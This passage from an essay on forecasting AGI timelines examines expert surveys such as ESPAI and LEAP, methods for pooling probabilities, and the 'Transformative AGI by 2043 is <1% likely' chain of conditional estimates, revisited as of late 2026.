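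Only the fixed-years form could produce a zero, because respondents who named years were not asked about probabilities below 10%. Their median for FAOL was 40 years until a 10% chance, which implies a chance below 10% within ten years but doesn't show how far below. About half of the 774 people asked about FAOL received the fixed-years form, so the median of 0% summarises the answers of roughly 390 of the survey's 2,778 respondents, not all of whom wrote zero.

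Under both forms of the question, though, about 15% of respondents gave FAOL at least a 10% chance by 2033. When asked for the probability within ten years, the respondent at the 85th percentile answered 10%. When asked how many years it would take to reach a 10% chance, the respondent at the 15th percentile answered ten.

### Forecasting a verdict

A forecast can only be scored if somebody decides whether the event has happened, and people will probably argue about whether AGI has arrived even after it has. Some organisers have therefore asked forecasters to predict a verdict on whether AGI exists. The XPT used Nick Bostrom's verdict, and LEAP used that of a majority of its panel.

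Verdicts can be wrong, and this matters most when the probability is low. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a probability *p*. She thinks Bostrom would affirm it with probability *h* if it existed, and with probability *f* if it didn't. Her answer should be

*p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

The superforecasters' median answer for 2030 was 1%. Someone who gives AGI itself only a 0.1% chance could reach that figure by adding a 0.9% chance that Bostrom declares its arrival prematurely. Someone who gives AGI a 3% chance could also answer 1% if she thinks Bostrom would be slow to commit himself and has only a one in three chance of affirming it in time. Their answers would match even though their probabilities for AGI differ by a factor of 30. A 0.9% chance of a false alarm makes up nearly the whole answer when the event has a 0.1% probability, but it would hardly matter if the probability were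 50%.

A panel's majority verdict depends less on one person's temperament, but it still depends on the definition of AGI. In its account of the 2026 results, the Forecasting Research Institute compares AGI with a 90th-percentile professional in the main text, but defines it in a footnote as outperforming the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a stricter standard. The experts' median year was 2050 and LEAP is a three-year project, so someone would also have to reassemble a panel to hold the vote.

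### The dispute over LEAP's three scenarios

LEAP's first wave, in 2025, included a question of this kind that caused a public argument. Panelists read three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, finishes years of research in days or weeks and develops new cures for cancer. Panelists then predicted what percentage of the panel, at the end of 2030, would choose each description as the best match for reality. The experts' average prediction was 23% for "rapid" and 28% for "slow".

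The institute wrote in its November 2025 report that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) objected that the survey had not asked anyone for a probability. Someone who forecasts that a candidate will win 55% of the vote might put her probability of winning at 70% or 90%, not 55%. Bouchard also imagined asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain volcano has erupted. The true figure will be close to 100% if it has erupted and close to 0% if it hasn't, so someone who thinks an eruption slightly less likely than not might reasonably answer 0%.

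In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the pseudonymous writer titotal identified three quantities that the report had confused: the probability of rapid progress, the probability that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice, and the share of the panel that will choose it. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 23% probability. She thinks the panel's most common choice would be "rapid" with 90% probability if progress were rapid, and with 20% probability if it were slower. Her estimate of the second quantity should then be 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%. The institute had asked for the third quantity, mentioned the second in a footnote and reported the first. Panelists probably confused them too, since the question was three and a half pages long and one superforecaster admitted that he had.

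The institute corrected the wording in both the report and its public announcement, which now state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". Its researchers defended the question, saying they wanted something they could score in 2030, when people may still disagree about which scenario came true. Ezra Karger of the institute added that a panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still give useful information by predicting how everyone else will vote. He also argued that the report's main findings each rested on several pieces of evidence, and titotal accepted this. Titotal proposed asking for the probability directly and putting the scoreable questions next to it.

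A predicted share can be turned back into a probability, but only with assumptions about the panel. Suppose a panelist's 23% is the average share she expects across all the ways the decade could go. (That is the best answer under LEAP's scoring, which penalises squared errors.) The probability she gives to rapid progress then depends on how she expects her colleagues to vote:

| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing it if progress is slower | Implied probability of rapid progress |
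|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 80% | 10% | 19% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

Even a sceptic who gives rapid progress one chance in a thousand could honestly answer 23%, if she expects about that share of her colleagues to overrate the progress made. The figure therefore can't show that experts reject very low estimates. It can still be scored in 2030 and compared with other groups' answers to the same question, as long as the groups misread the question in similar ways.

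Bouchard first objected that the scenarios gave panelists no option below "slow", in which AI handles about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours and robots in some homes can load a dishwasher. Calling this slow might lead people to treat it as the least that could happen. Bouchard gave it less than one chance in a thousand by the end of 2030, and pointed out that Metaculus forecasters didn't expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032. A co-author of the report replied that "best matching" also covers worlds with less progress than the slow scenario, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. The programming part of that last view has since gained support, because by late 2026 the strongest models often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day. The household robots are a stronger reason to doubt the scenario. Testing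 whether the labels shifted anyone's answer would require giving another group a different set of scenarios.

A later study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), asked for probabilities directly. It gave respondents slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030 and asked how likely each was to be the closest match. Economists gave "rapid" an average probability of 14%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same name (2026). That is lower than LEAP's 23%, as one would expect if predicted shares tend to exceed low probabilities. But LEAP's average covered several kinds of expert and came from an earlier survey, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

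### Rereading "50% by 2047"

The best-known figure from the 2023 ESPAI is the 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. The raw answers can be used to estimate the probability the same researchers would have given for 2047 under the other wordings.

In Adamczewski's tables, the people who gave probabilities for fixed years put the chance of HLMI, on average, at 34.7% within 20 years and 54.6% within 40. The year 2047 was 24 years away, a fifth of the way between those two points. If the probability rises evenly between them, it is about 39% by 2047.

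The second step is to ask about occupations instead of tasks. The average probability given for full automation of labor (FAOL) was 12.3% within 20 years and 24.7% within 50. Interpolating gives about 14% at 24 years, so the headline would become "14% by 2047".

These are averages, to match how the survey's organisers pooled answers. The same calculation with medians gives 34% for HLMI and 3% for FAOL. So in October 2023, a journalist could have used the same survey to report the chance of human-level AI by 2047 as 50%, 39%, 34%, 14% or 3%.

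## How many answers are combined into one curve

Two of those figures, 14% and 3%, come from the same answers and differ only because one is the mean and the other is the median. The respondents never saw that choice, and every published curve depends on similar choices.

To build the 2023 curves, Grace and colleagues left out unusable answers, about 8% of the total, and replaced "never" with 100,000,000 years. They then fitted a gamma curve to each person's three year-probability pairs and averaged everyone's curves year by year. The estimates of 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047 for HLMI are points on the averaged curve.

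### Fitting a curve to three points

A gamma curve has two adjustable parameters, shape and scale, so it can pass through two points but usually not three. Adamczewski checked the individual fits and found the typical one acceptable. In the poor fits, the curve tended to match two points and miss the third badly. The missed point was always the 10% or the 90% one, never the 50% one.

The cause is the way Grace and colleagues measured error. They chose the curve with the smallest total squared difference between the stated probabilities *p* and the fitted ones *q*:

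(*p*₁ − *q*₁)² + (*p*₂ − *q*₂)² + (*p*₃ − *q*₃)²

By this measure, an error of five percentage points is equally bad at 50% and at 99%. Suppose a respondent thinks current methods might just work but otherwise expects a long wait, and gives HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 50 and 90% within 100. The gamma curve with the smallest squared error gives about 0.8%, 52% and 88%. It is close at the two later dates, but it lowers her odds of HLMI within five years by a factor of about 13. Adamczewski found an error of that size at the 10% point of a fit to real answers, which was worse than 84% of the other fits. In another poor fit, a respondent's 90% became 99.98%.

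He recommends a different measure, the log loss, which sums −[*p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*)] over the three points. Turning 10% into 0.8% adds more than nine times as much to this loss as missing 50% by the same distance. He also tried more flexible curves that pass through all three points exactly.

Neither change moved the pooled curve much, and Adamczewski doesn't fully understand why. Averaging probably explains part of it. If one respondent in six had a probability nine percentage points lower at the five-year mark and the others stayed the same, the average would fall by only 1.5 points. So the poor fits seem to have little effect on the pooled curve, but they could distort a count of how many respondents give HLMI less than a 1% chance within five years.

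### Three ways to pool

For any one year, the fitted curves supply a list of probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, one per person. There are three common ways to turn them into a single number:

- The mean is (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n*.
- The median is the middle value once the probabilities are in order, or the midpoint of the middle two if *n* is even.
- The geometric mean of odds starts from each person's odds, *o*₁ to *o*ₙ. The pooled odds are *O* = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*), and the pooled probability is *O*/(1 + *O*).

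The last rule is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds. Evidence multiplies odds, so it adds to their logarithms. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that if all the forecasters started from the same probability, the pooled figure is what a hypothetical expert would believe after seeing evidence of average strength.

Adamczewski compares two pairs of forecasts, 1% with 10% and 0.1% with 10%. The means are 5.5% and 5.05%, which are nearly the same. For the geometric mean of odds, the first pair gives 1/99 × 1/9 = 1/891, whose square root is about 1/30, or a probability of 3.2%. The second gives 1/999 × 1/9 = 1/8,991, whose square root is about 1/95, or 1.0%. Two more rows show where this leads:

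| Forecasts | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 10% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.1% and 10% | 5.05% | 1.0% |
| 0.001% and 10% | 5.0005% | 0.1% |
| 0% and 10% | 5% | 0% |

However low the sceptic's estimate is, the mean stays at 5% or above. The median of two estimates is the same as their mean, but in a larger group it depends only on the middle one or two estimates, so a sceptic at the low end could lower their estimate from 1% to 0.001% without changing it. A published mean or median therefore can't show whether the sceptics in a group meant one in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand.

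The choice of pooling rule matters less for more likely events. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) proves that the mean of two forecasts and their geometric mean of odds always fall on the same side of 50%, so someone who only wants to know whether two forecasts together make AGI more likely than not can use either.

One can also pool the years instead of the probabilities, but a plain average of years is useless here. For full automation of labor (FAOL), the mean wait until a 10% chance was about 508,000 years. Two answers of "never" among the roughly 390 people who received that form of the question would be enough to produce this mean. The median of the years avoids this problem and gives the same curve as the median of the probabilities.

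### Zeros, floors and trimming

The geometric mean of odds has a serious drawback for surveys. A probability of 0% has odds of zero, so one such answer among a thousand makes the pooled probability 0%. An answer of 100% has infinite odds and pulls the result to 100%. If a group contains both, the result is undefined. Adamczewski couldn't use this rule on the 2023 data, because for nearly every year many of the fitted curves were indistinguishable from 0 or 1, and many respondents had typed 0% or 100% themselves. (Computers add a bias of their own. They can store a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, but they round 1 − 10⁻¹⁸ to exactly 1, so very high probabilities become certainties while equally extreme low ones don't.)

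One remedy, called winsorizing, is to raise every answer below some floor to the floor, and to lower very high answers in the same way. Suppose nine forecasters give 10% and one gives 0%. The mean is 9%, and the geometric mean of odds depends on the floor:

| Floor | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8.0% |
| 0.1% | 6.5% |
| 0.01% | 5.2% |
| One in a million | 3.4% |
| None | 0% |

Every row uses the same forecasts, and only the analyst's choice of floor differs. Adamczewski rejects the method for headline results for this reason, but he did use it to examine the ordinary mean. For both HLMI and FAOL, the mean roughly matched the result of raising every forecast below 10% to 10%, lowering every forecast above 90% to 90%, and then taking the geometric mean of odds. He finds this extreme, since the survey itself asked half its respondents for the years by which they put the probability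 at 10% and 90%.

Another remedy is to discard the lowest and highest answers and average the rest, as Jose, Grushka-Cockayne and Lichtendahl (2014) propose in *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem*. The more a crowd disagrees, the more underconfident its average curve tends to be, and trimming the extremes corrects for this. When forecasters are overconfident and think alike, the average is overconfident too, and Jose and colleagues recommend discarding the moderate answers instead. In related work, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues also recommend a trimmed average, because they found that ranges taken from the mean contained the true value too often and ranges taken from the median contained it too rarely.

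For AGI in the next few years, trimming would usually lower the estimate. The low answers are bunched near zero and the high ones are spread out, so discarding equal numbers from both ends removes more probability from the top. Jose and colleagues could measure how much trimming helps because they tested their method on economic surveys with known outcomes, which AGI forecasts don't have yet.

### What "10% by 2027" can hide

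If eight of ten researchers give HLMI a 1% chance by some year and the other two give it 46%, the mean is 10%, although nobody's estimate is close to that. The median is 1% and the geometric mean of odds is 2.4%. Dropping one answer from each end gives a mean of 6.6%, and dropping two gives 1%. Ten researchers who all said 10% would have the same mean, but with the divided group a reader would want to find out what the two know, or think they know, that the eight don't.

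The real respondents were less sharply divided about HLMI, but still disagreed widely. When asked how many years it would take to reach a 10% chance, the respondent at the 15th percentile said two and the one at the 85th said twenty, so the middle 70% of answers ran from 2025 to 2043, counting from 2023. Respondents were more polarised about FAOL. Adamczewski's charts for 2080 and 2100 show one cluster of respondents near 0% and another near 100%, with the average in between.

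For all six milestones he plotted, including four single occupations, the median starts below the mean and later rises above it. Reporting the mean therefore makes both early and very late arrivals look more likely than reporting the median would.

The narrow 95% confidence band around the pooled curve in the published graph shows how precisely the survey measured the average opinion, but it can easily give the impression that respondents agreed. If individual answers for some year have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the average of 1,714 of them is accurate to within about 1.4 points. Adamczewski notes that a band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole graph. Grace and colleagues point out that the band was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 only because more people answered.

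A pooled curve can be wide because individual experts are unsure or because confident experts disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* finds that uncertainty within each expert and disagreement between experts each account for roughly half of the total variance in its forecasts.

### The 2024 reanalysis

Adamczewski's own version of the 2023 results pools the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight, uses the flexible curves and takes the median:

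| | 20% by | 50% by | 80% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks and occupations together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |
| HLMI as published, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |

His curve starts later and ends slightly earlier, with 55 years between its 20% and 80% points instead of 79. A forum post that drew attention to it was titled *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*. The title is fair to readers who had heard only the HLMI date, but the experts' answers hadn't changed. Two separate choices moved the dates.

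The published HLMI curve is at about 51% in 2048. The published FAOL curve reaches 10% in 2037 and 20% in 2051, so it is at about 18% in 2048. The two average about 34%, and Adamczewski's figure is 20%. Including the occupations question therefore lowers the estimate by about 17 points, and replacing the mean with the median accounts for nearly all of the remaining 14.

He rates his confidence that the median is an improvement as "very low", and says he chose it only because it gives the same result for years and for probabilities. He has moderate confidence in combining the two questions, and very high confidence in showing the range of individual answers, which doesn't change any dates. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* recommends his report and the open code released with it, which anyone can use to apply a different rule to the same data.

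That range is very wide. A quarter of respondents put the chance of automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. In odds, those two figures differ by a factor of about 150. For 2103, the middle half of answers runs from 25% to 100%. Some of this spread comes from wording, since the pool mixes people who answered different questions, and Adamczewski concedes that a purist might call expert opinion unstable rather than divided. Even so, a forecaster who gives automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance agrees with a quarter of this sample, which the published figure of 50% by 2047 doesn't show.

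### When an extreme answer deserves more weight

No formula that uses only people's probabilities can give the right answer in both of two examples from a discussion under *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an essay defending the mean, because the numbers in them are identical. In the first, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million, and a tenth, who is simply wrong, puts it at one in ten. The mean is about one in 100, which would make the ticket a bargain. In the second, the question is whether you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine people say one in 100 million, based on the sequence's length. The tenth has looked it up, found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says one in ten. Here the nine should defer to the tenth.

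Tammet and colleagues work out which rule for combining forecasts is exactly right, depending on how the forecasters arrived at their numbers. The mean is right if the forecasts describe alternative cases, only one of which holds, and their weights match the chances of those cases. For example, one forecaster might assume that current methods are enough for AGI and another that they aren't. If the two assumptions are equally likely to be true, and the forecasts under them are 10% and 0.1%, the combined forecast is 5.05%. Making the 0.1% forecast even lower would hardly change the result, because that forecast applies only if current methods aren't enough.

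If the forecasters instead have separate evidence about the same case, even the geometric mean of odds can be too moderate. Suppose both started from a probability π, and their evidence is independent whether or not AGI is coming. The correct pooled odds are then

*o*₁ × *o*₂ × (1 − π)/π

If two forecasters both started at 10% and came down to 1% for unrelated reasons, combining their evidence gives odds of 1/99 × 1/99 × 9, or 1 to 1,089, a probability of about 0.09%. That is lower than either forecast, so no average of the two could produce it. If they had both started at 0.1% and moved up to 1%, the same formula would give about 9%. If they had read the same paper and drawn the same conclusion from it, the combined probability would still be 1%.

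Pooled forecasts often improve when analysts move them further from 50%, a correction called extremizing. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) offers an explanation, based on a model in which a small correction of this kind is more likely to help a pooled forecast than harm it when forecasters hold different amounts of information. Han and Budescu (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, describe a common formula, which raises the odds to a power γ, and review studies of a large geopolitical tournament in which a γ above 1 improved accuracy. Experts' forecasts needed less correction than other forecasters', and medians needed less than means. The formula has a proportionally larger effect near zero, so a γ of 1.5 turns 40% into 35% but 1% into 0.1%. Nobody can yet check which γ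 suits forecasts of AGI, so this tenfold reduction would rest on a γ estimated from geopolitical questions.

There are also reasons to give extreme answers less weight. *Average probabilities, not log odds* points out that one unreliable person can move an average of log odds as far as they like, but can move the mean of a large group's probabilities only a little. Pooling odds can also produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose three experts divide the future into three periods, with "never" included in the last, and each gives 50% to a different period and 25% to each of the others. Pooling by the geometric mean of odds gives each period about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%, while the mean of the probabilities gives each period one third, for a total of 100%.

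The best way to combine answers also depends on what the number is for. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) argues that the choice of rule should depend on how the forecasts will be scored. It pairs the geometric mean of odds with a logarithmic score, under which the difference between 1% and 0.1% can be large. Someone deciding whether to prepare for AGI may care more about the arithmetic mean. If preparing is worthwhile at any probability above 3%, and two equally credible advisers say 10% and 0.1%, the arithmetic mean of 5.05% is high enough to justify preparing, but the geometric mean of odds, 1.0%, is not. Preparing is the better choice if each adviser is equally likely to be the one to trust.

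A 0% that is only a rounded survey answer deserves little extra weight for being extreme, but a 0.1% backed by a written argument could deserve much more if the argument is sound and raises something the other forecasters hadn't already considered.

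## Low estimates reached by multiplying many conditions

The best-known written argument for a probability below 1% is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023). It lists ten conditions that must all hold for AGI to arrive by 2043, estimates the probability of each, and multiplies them to get 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote it for the Open Philanthropy contest, whose judges had put the probability between about 10% and about 45%. Neither author is a sceptic about AI in general. Ted Sanders worked as an engineer at OpenAI and had won prizes in several forecasting competitions, including the XPT. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK. They had suspected that the answer would be below 10%, but were surprised that it was below 1%.

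### The definition and the ten conditions

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use "transformative AGI" for AI that meets the contest's definition, which means it must be quick and affordable to train and able to do nearly all valuable work at about human cost or less. They set the cost limit at $25 an hour, which must cover computing, a share of the training costs and a robot body where the job needs one. This limit is generous, since about 90% of the world's workers earn less than that. They are stricter about scale, because they interpret the contest's rules as requiring the systems to be at work in large numbers by the deadline. AI that could do only half of all valuable work would not qualify, nor would robots that could do most manual jobs but cost too much to replace low-paid workers.

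| Condition | Probability, given the ones above | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI exist | 60% | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enough | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't delay AGI past the deadline | 70% | 0.74% |
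| AI itself doesn't cause such a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars don't | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions don't | 95% | 0.40% |

(AI might cause a delay if, for example, an expensive superhuman system warned people to stop.)

Multiplying is correct as long as each probability assumes that all the earlier conditions hold. For ten conditions A₁ to A₁₀, with the bar meaning "given",

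P(all ten) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × P(A₃ | A₁, A₂) × … × P(A₁₀ | A₁, …, A₉)

Multiplying the probabilities of several conditions can produce a badly wrong forecast if each probability doesn't assume that the earlier conditions were met. In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages and gave him a 50% chance at each, which comes to 1 in 64, or about 2%. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than he seemed at the start, so his chance of surviving the sixth should be higher than 50%.

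Allyn-Feuer and Sanders discuss this example and believe they have avoided the mistake. In a world on course for AGI, they expect companies to build chip factories and power plants much faster than otherwise. They also expect more wars, because a country that sees a rival about to automate its economy may attack while it still can.

### Where the numbers come from

The running-cost condition has the lowest probability, and it depends on an estimate of how much computing a human brain does. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put this at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ arithmetic operations per second, at least 10,000 times the figure researcher Ajeya Cotra used in an earlier forecast. They rely partly on an experiment in which it took about 1,000 artificial neurons to reproduce the behaviour of one real neuron. On the best chips of 2023, a brain's worth of computing would have cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an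 hour. To meet the condition, that cost has to fall by a factor of about 100,000. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect chips to become 10 to 100 times more cost-effective, so AGI would also have to use a thousandth of a brain's computing or less.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that nobody knows how much computing power AGI will need. They spread their probability evenly over ten levels, from a hundred-thousandth of the computing power of a human brain to a hundred thousand times as much, and combine these with five levels of chip improvement. The combinations in which running AGI costs less than $25 an hour add up to 16%. Several others cost almost exactly $25, and counting those as successes would raise the figure to about a quarter.

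The obstacle to learning is time. People need 20 to 30 years to master complex jobs, largely through trial and error. Faster computers don't always shorten this, because an AI chef that has to bake a hundred soufflés one after another, improving each time, still has to wait for the oven. Simulations, recordings of people at work, or many copies learning in parallel might avoid the delay, and the estimated chance that they will do so for nearly every job in time is 40%.

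Under the robot condition, a robot body that lasts 20,000 hours can cost about $200,000. Doing a tenth of the world's work might take 40 million new robots a year. The estimate for chips and power is an average over seven possible levels of need, with success almost certain at the two lowest levels and almost impossible at the two highest.

The remaining figures are based on other people's forecasts and on history. A 40% chance of a severe war, mostly over Taiwan, multiplied by a 75% chance that it delays AGI past the deadline, gives a 30% chance that war causes AGI to miss the deadline. A 10% chance of a depression within twenty years, multiplied by a 50% chance that it causes such a delay, gives 5%.

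### How far the total moves

The geometric mean of the ten factors is 58%, so the product is the same as if every condition had a 58% chance. Small changes to that typical figure have large effects:

| Every condition has a probability of | All ten hold |
|---|---|
| 58% | 0.4% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

Someone who is only moderately more optimistic about each condition can therefore end up far above 1%. For example, replacing every factor with its square root turns 60% into 77%, 70% into 84% and 90% into 95%. Only the running-cost factor changes drastically, from 16% to 40%. The product rises about sixteenfold, from 0.4% to 6.3%.

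Changing only a few factors still leaves the estimate low. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invite readers to enter their own numbers and predict that they will struggle to reach 10%. Setting robots and chip production to 100% and the cost condition to 80% gives only 7%. Removing all five kinds of delay gives 1.1%, so the estimate is very low even without the paper's assumptions about Taiwan or pandemics.

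The definition matters more. The contest's organisers had said that their real interest was the danger AI might pose to humanity's survival, and an AGI could be dangerous while costing far more than $25 an hour and having no body. Without the conditions on running cost and robots, the same figures give 4.2%. Removing the condition on chip production as well, since a dangerous AGI needn't do a tenth of the world's work, gives 9%. A reader could therefore accept every number in the essay and still put the probability of a dangerous AGI by 2043 at more than twenty times the essay's final estimate.

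### Conditions that overlap

When the essay appeared online, one critic asked what the 60% for algorithms meant. Sanders answered that it was the chance of having algorithms by 2043 that could learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and computing. This makes the estimate clearer but adds to the worry that the conditions overlap, because the next two are about time and computing. If "realistic" already excludes algorithms that take decades to train or cost a fortune to run, the essay counts the same difficulty twice. In the most extreme case, the cost condition already includes the first two, since an AGI can't run cheaply unless it exists and has learned its job. Dropping those two raises the overall estimate to 1.7%.

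The evidence for the different conditions also overlaps. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use the slow progress of self-driving cars to argue both that good enough algorithms don't exist and that learning from the real world takes a long time. The same critic pointed out that, by the essay's own estimate of the brain's computing power, the cars of 2023 also had far too little to drive like people. Any one of these explanations would be enough to explain the delay, so the delay can't fully support all of them. Sanders called this an excellent argument but hesitated to change his estimate, because the cars still coped badly with unfamiliar roads and odd situations.

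Another critic doubted that the probabilities of delay were conditional on the other steps succeeding. If chip production has grown enormously, less of it will probably depend on Taiwan. Strict regulation would also have held back algorithms and chips, so a world in which both have succeeded is less likely to have strict regulation. Sanders explained that the five probabilities apply to a world that would otherwise reach AGI in time, and conceded that the one for Taiwan might be too anchored to where factories stand today. The objection is sound but can't change the estimate much, since the five delays together only lower it from 1.1% to 0.4%.

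### Necessary, or merely helpful

Multiplying conditional probabilities gives the right probability for an outcome only if every condition is necessary. Suppose a project succeeds when the total of five independent, symmetrically distributed scores is above its average, which has a 50% chance. The chance that all five scores are above their averages is 1 in 32, or about 3%, but the project can succeed without all five. Making each probability conditional on the others wouldn't raise the 3%, because the scores are independent and each probability would stay at 50%.

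Much of what AGI needs can be traded off in this way. Better algorithms need less computing, and so fewer chips and power plants, and a cleverer AI might do the same job with a clumsier robot. The essay accounts for part of this trade-off by combining software and hardware in the cost condition and by averaging over different chip requirements.

Sanders also had a good reply about robots. He argued that plenty of people around the world would operate a robot remotely for a dollar an hour, yet hardly anyone hires them to do so. This suggests that the robots of 2023 weren't good enough even with a human in control. But it doesn't show how good robots would need to be if the AI controlling them were much better than a human operator, or could design better robots.

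The most damaging objection is that the list leaves out some routes to AGI. The essay includes five ways for the world to fall off course but none for it to get back on. A critic proposed three: an international race like the one to the Moon, an expensive superintelligent AI that supplies the missing breakthroughs, and an economic boom that floods AI with money. If each has a 5% chance of putting the world back on course, the chance that at least one does is 14%. The probability of AGI by 2043 is then also about 14%, with almost none of it coming from the original chain. If each has only a 1% chance, the probability of AGI by 2043 is 3.3%.

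As the critic acknowledged, the 5% figures are invented, and it is harder to put a world decades away from AGI back on course than to derail one that barely makes the deadline. Sanders agreed that the essay had given these routes no probability of their own, that including them leads to much higher numbers, and that doing so was "very reasonable". When a chain comes to 0.4%, one overlooked route with a 1% chance of success more than triples the total, so the result depends less on the ten listed probabilities than on whether the list is complete.

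### The multiple stage fallacy and the defence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, uses the term "multiple stage fallacy" for dividing an event into stages, giving each a reasonable-looking probability, and multiplying these to get a tiny one. This can make almost any event look improbable, including many that have happened, because people rarely give a stage 99%, even when that is warranted, and seldom consider how the event could happen without that stage.

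In the discussion, Sanders defended the small product as a result of humility. He and Allyn-Feuer were unsure about every step, with estimates from 16% to 95%, and he thought their critics were more confident because they had to treat most steps as nearly certain. But multiplying many uncertain steps produces a confident forecast. A forecaster who has no idea about any of ten conditions and gives each 50% ends up 99.9% sure that AGI won't arrive. If she splits each condition in two and gives all twenty 50%, her probability of AGI falls to about one in a million, even though she has no new information.

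A better defence is that people tend to neglect how many things have to go right. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list 31 predictions, made between 1940 and 2023, of when self-driving cars would arrive. By their count, 27 had already proved too optimistic and the other four were still open. The list isn't a random sample (eight of the predictions come from the head of Tesla), but the pattern is familiar from other technologies. An impressive demonstration makes the remaining work look small, and writing out the steps reminds forecasters of it. One participant in the discussion added that businesses routinely estimate how many visitors will become customers by multiplying the rates for each step, and that this works better than guessing the total. But those businesses can measure each rate from thousands of visitors, and there is no comparable data for the steps to AGI.

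The essay also applies its method to a later deadline. With 2100 in place of 2043, most of the factors rise to between 85% and 99%, the learning condition is dropped, and the product is 41%, so the method doesn't always give tiny answers. The test can't show that the factors for 2043 are right, since the same two people supplied both sets of numbers, but it does show how steeply their estimates rise with later deadlines. Asked about 2053, Sanders guessed 3% "without much thought", over seven times the figure for 2043. The two also expect that if transformative AGI does come by 2043, it will probably come in the last five years before then, which leaves almost no probability for the next five years.

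Many of these disputes stem from a disagreement about how much AI will speed up its own development. Sanders agreed with his main critic that this was probably the biggest difference between them. If AI that is not yet AGI can do most research, it could improve algorithms, chips and robots together, so the conditions would tend to be met or missed together. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect a weaker effect. They point out that steam engines helped mine the coal that powered them, and computers help design better computers, yet progress stayed gradual in both cases. They also argue that money limits research more than brainpower does, since there are already millions of clever people whom nobody pays to work on AI. This argument is weaker for AI that costs much less than a researcher. They accept that such AI could speed up research enormously, but by their definition it would already be close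 to transformative AGI.

### The conditions at the end of 2026

About three and a half years of the essay's twenty-year period have passed, and the outlook for algorithms has improved most. In 2023, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders described GPT-4 as unreliable and poor at planning. The strongest models can now often do work that would take a skilled programmer a day. This progress supports a probability well above 60% for the algorithms condition, although that condition covers nearly all human work and programming is only a small part of it.

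Driving was one of the essay's main examples of a supposedly easy problem that AI had failed to solve. In November 2026, Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* reported that Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week. Waymo's own analysis found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. The same month, California barred the cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure. In 2023, Sanders had said he would leave his estimate alone if driverless taxis were common across the United States by 2030 but rare elsewhere, raise it if they could quickly learn to drive in new countries, and lower it if they still struggled with rare situations. By that standard, the rides so far are roughly what he expected.

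The learning condition is nearly untested. The essay predicted that AI would learn quickly on tasks where a computer can check answers quickly, such as code and mathematical proofs, but questioned whether it could do so where feedback is slow or costly. Sanders's examples were running a company and teaching children to swim, and success with code or proofs isn't evidence about either.

The coding agents now on the market provide indirect evidence about running costs. By the essay's estimate, a brain's worth of computing would have cost at least $250,000 an hour in 2023. These agents cost far less, so models that do a day's programming must use a tiny fraction of the computing that the essay attributes to a brain. This favours the cheap end of its range, at least for programming. Nobody can know what it costs to run AI on the remaining tasks until some system can do them.

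The chip condition would also be easier to meet if AGI needed fewer chips, and this might help more than new factories would. In the middle case, AGI needs ten million wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips. Output of AI chips would then have to grow by 36% a year for fifteen years, and a few good years are weak evidence that growth can last that long. The robot condition is further from being met. In 2025 forecasters on Metaculus didn't expect even one reliable household robot until mid-2032, and meeting the essay's deadline would take tens of millions of capable robots about ten years later.

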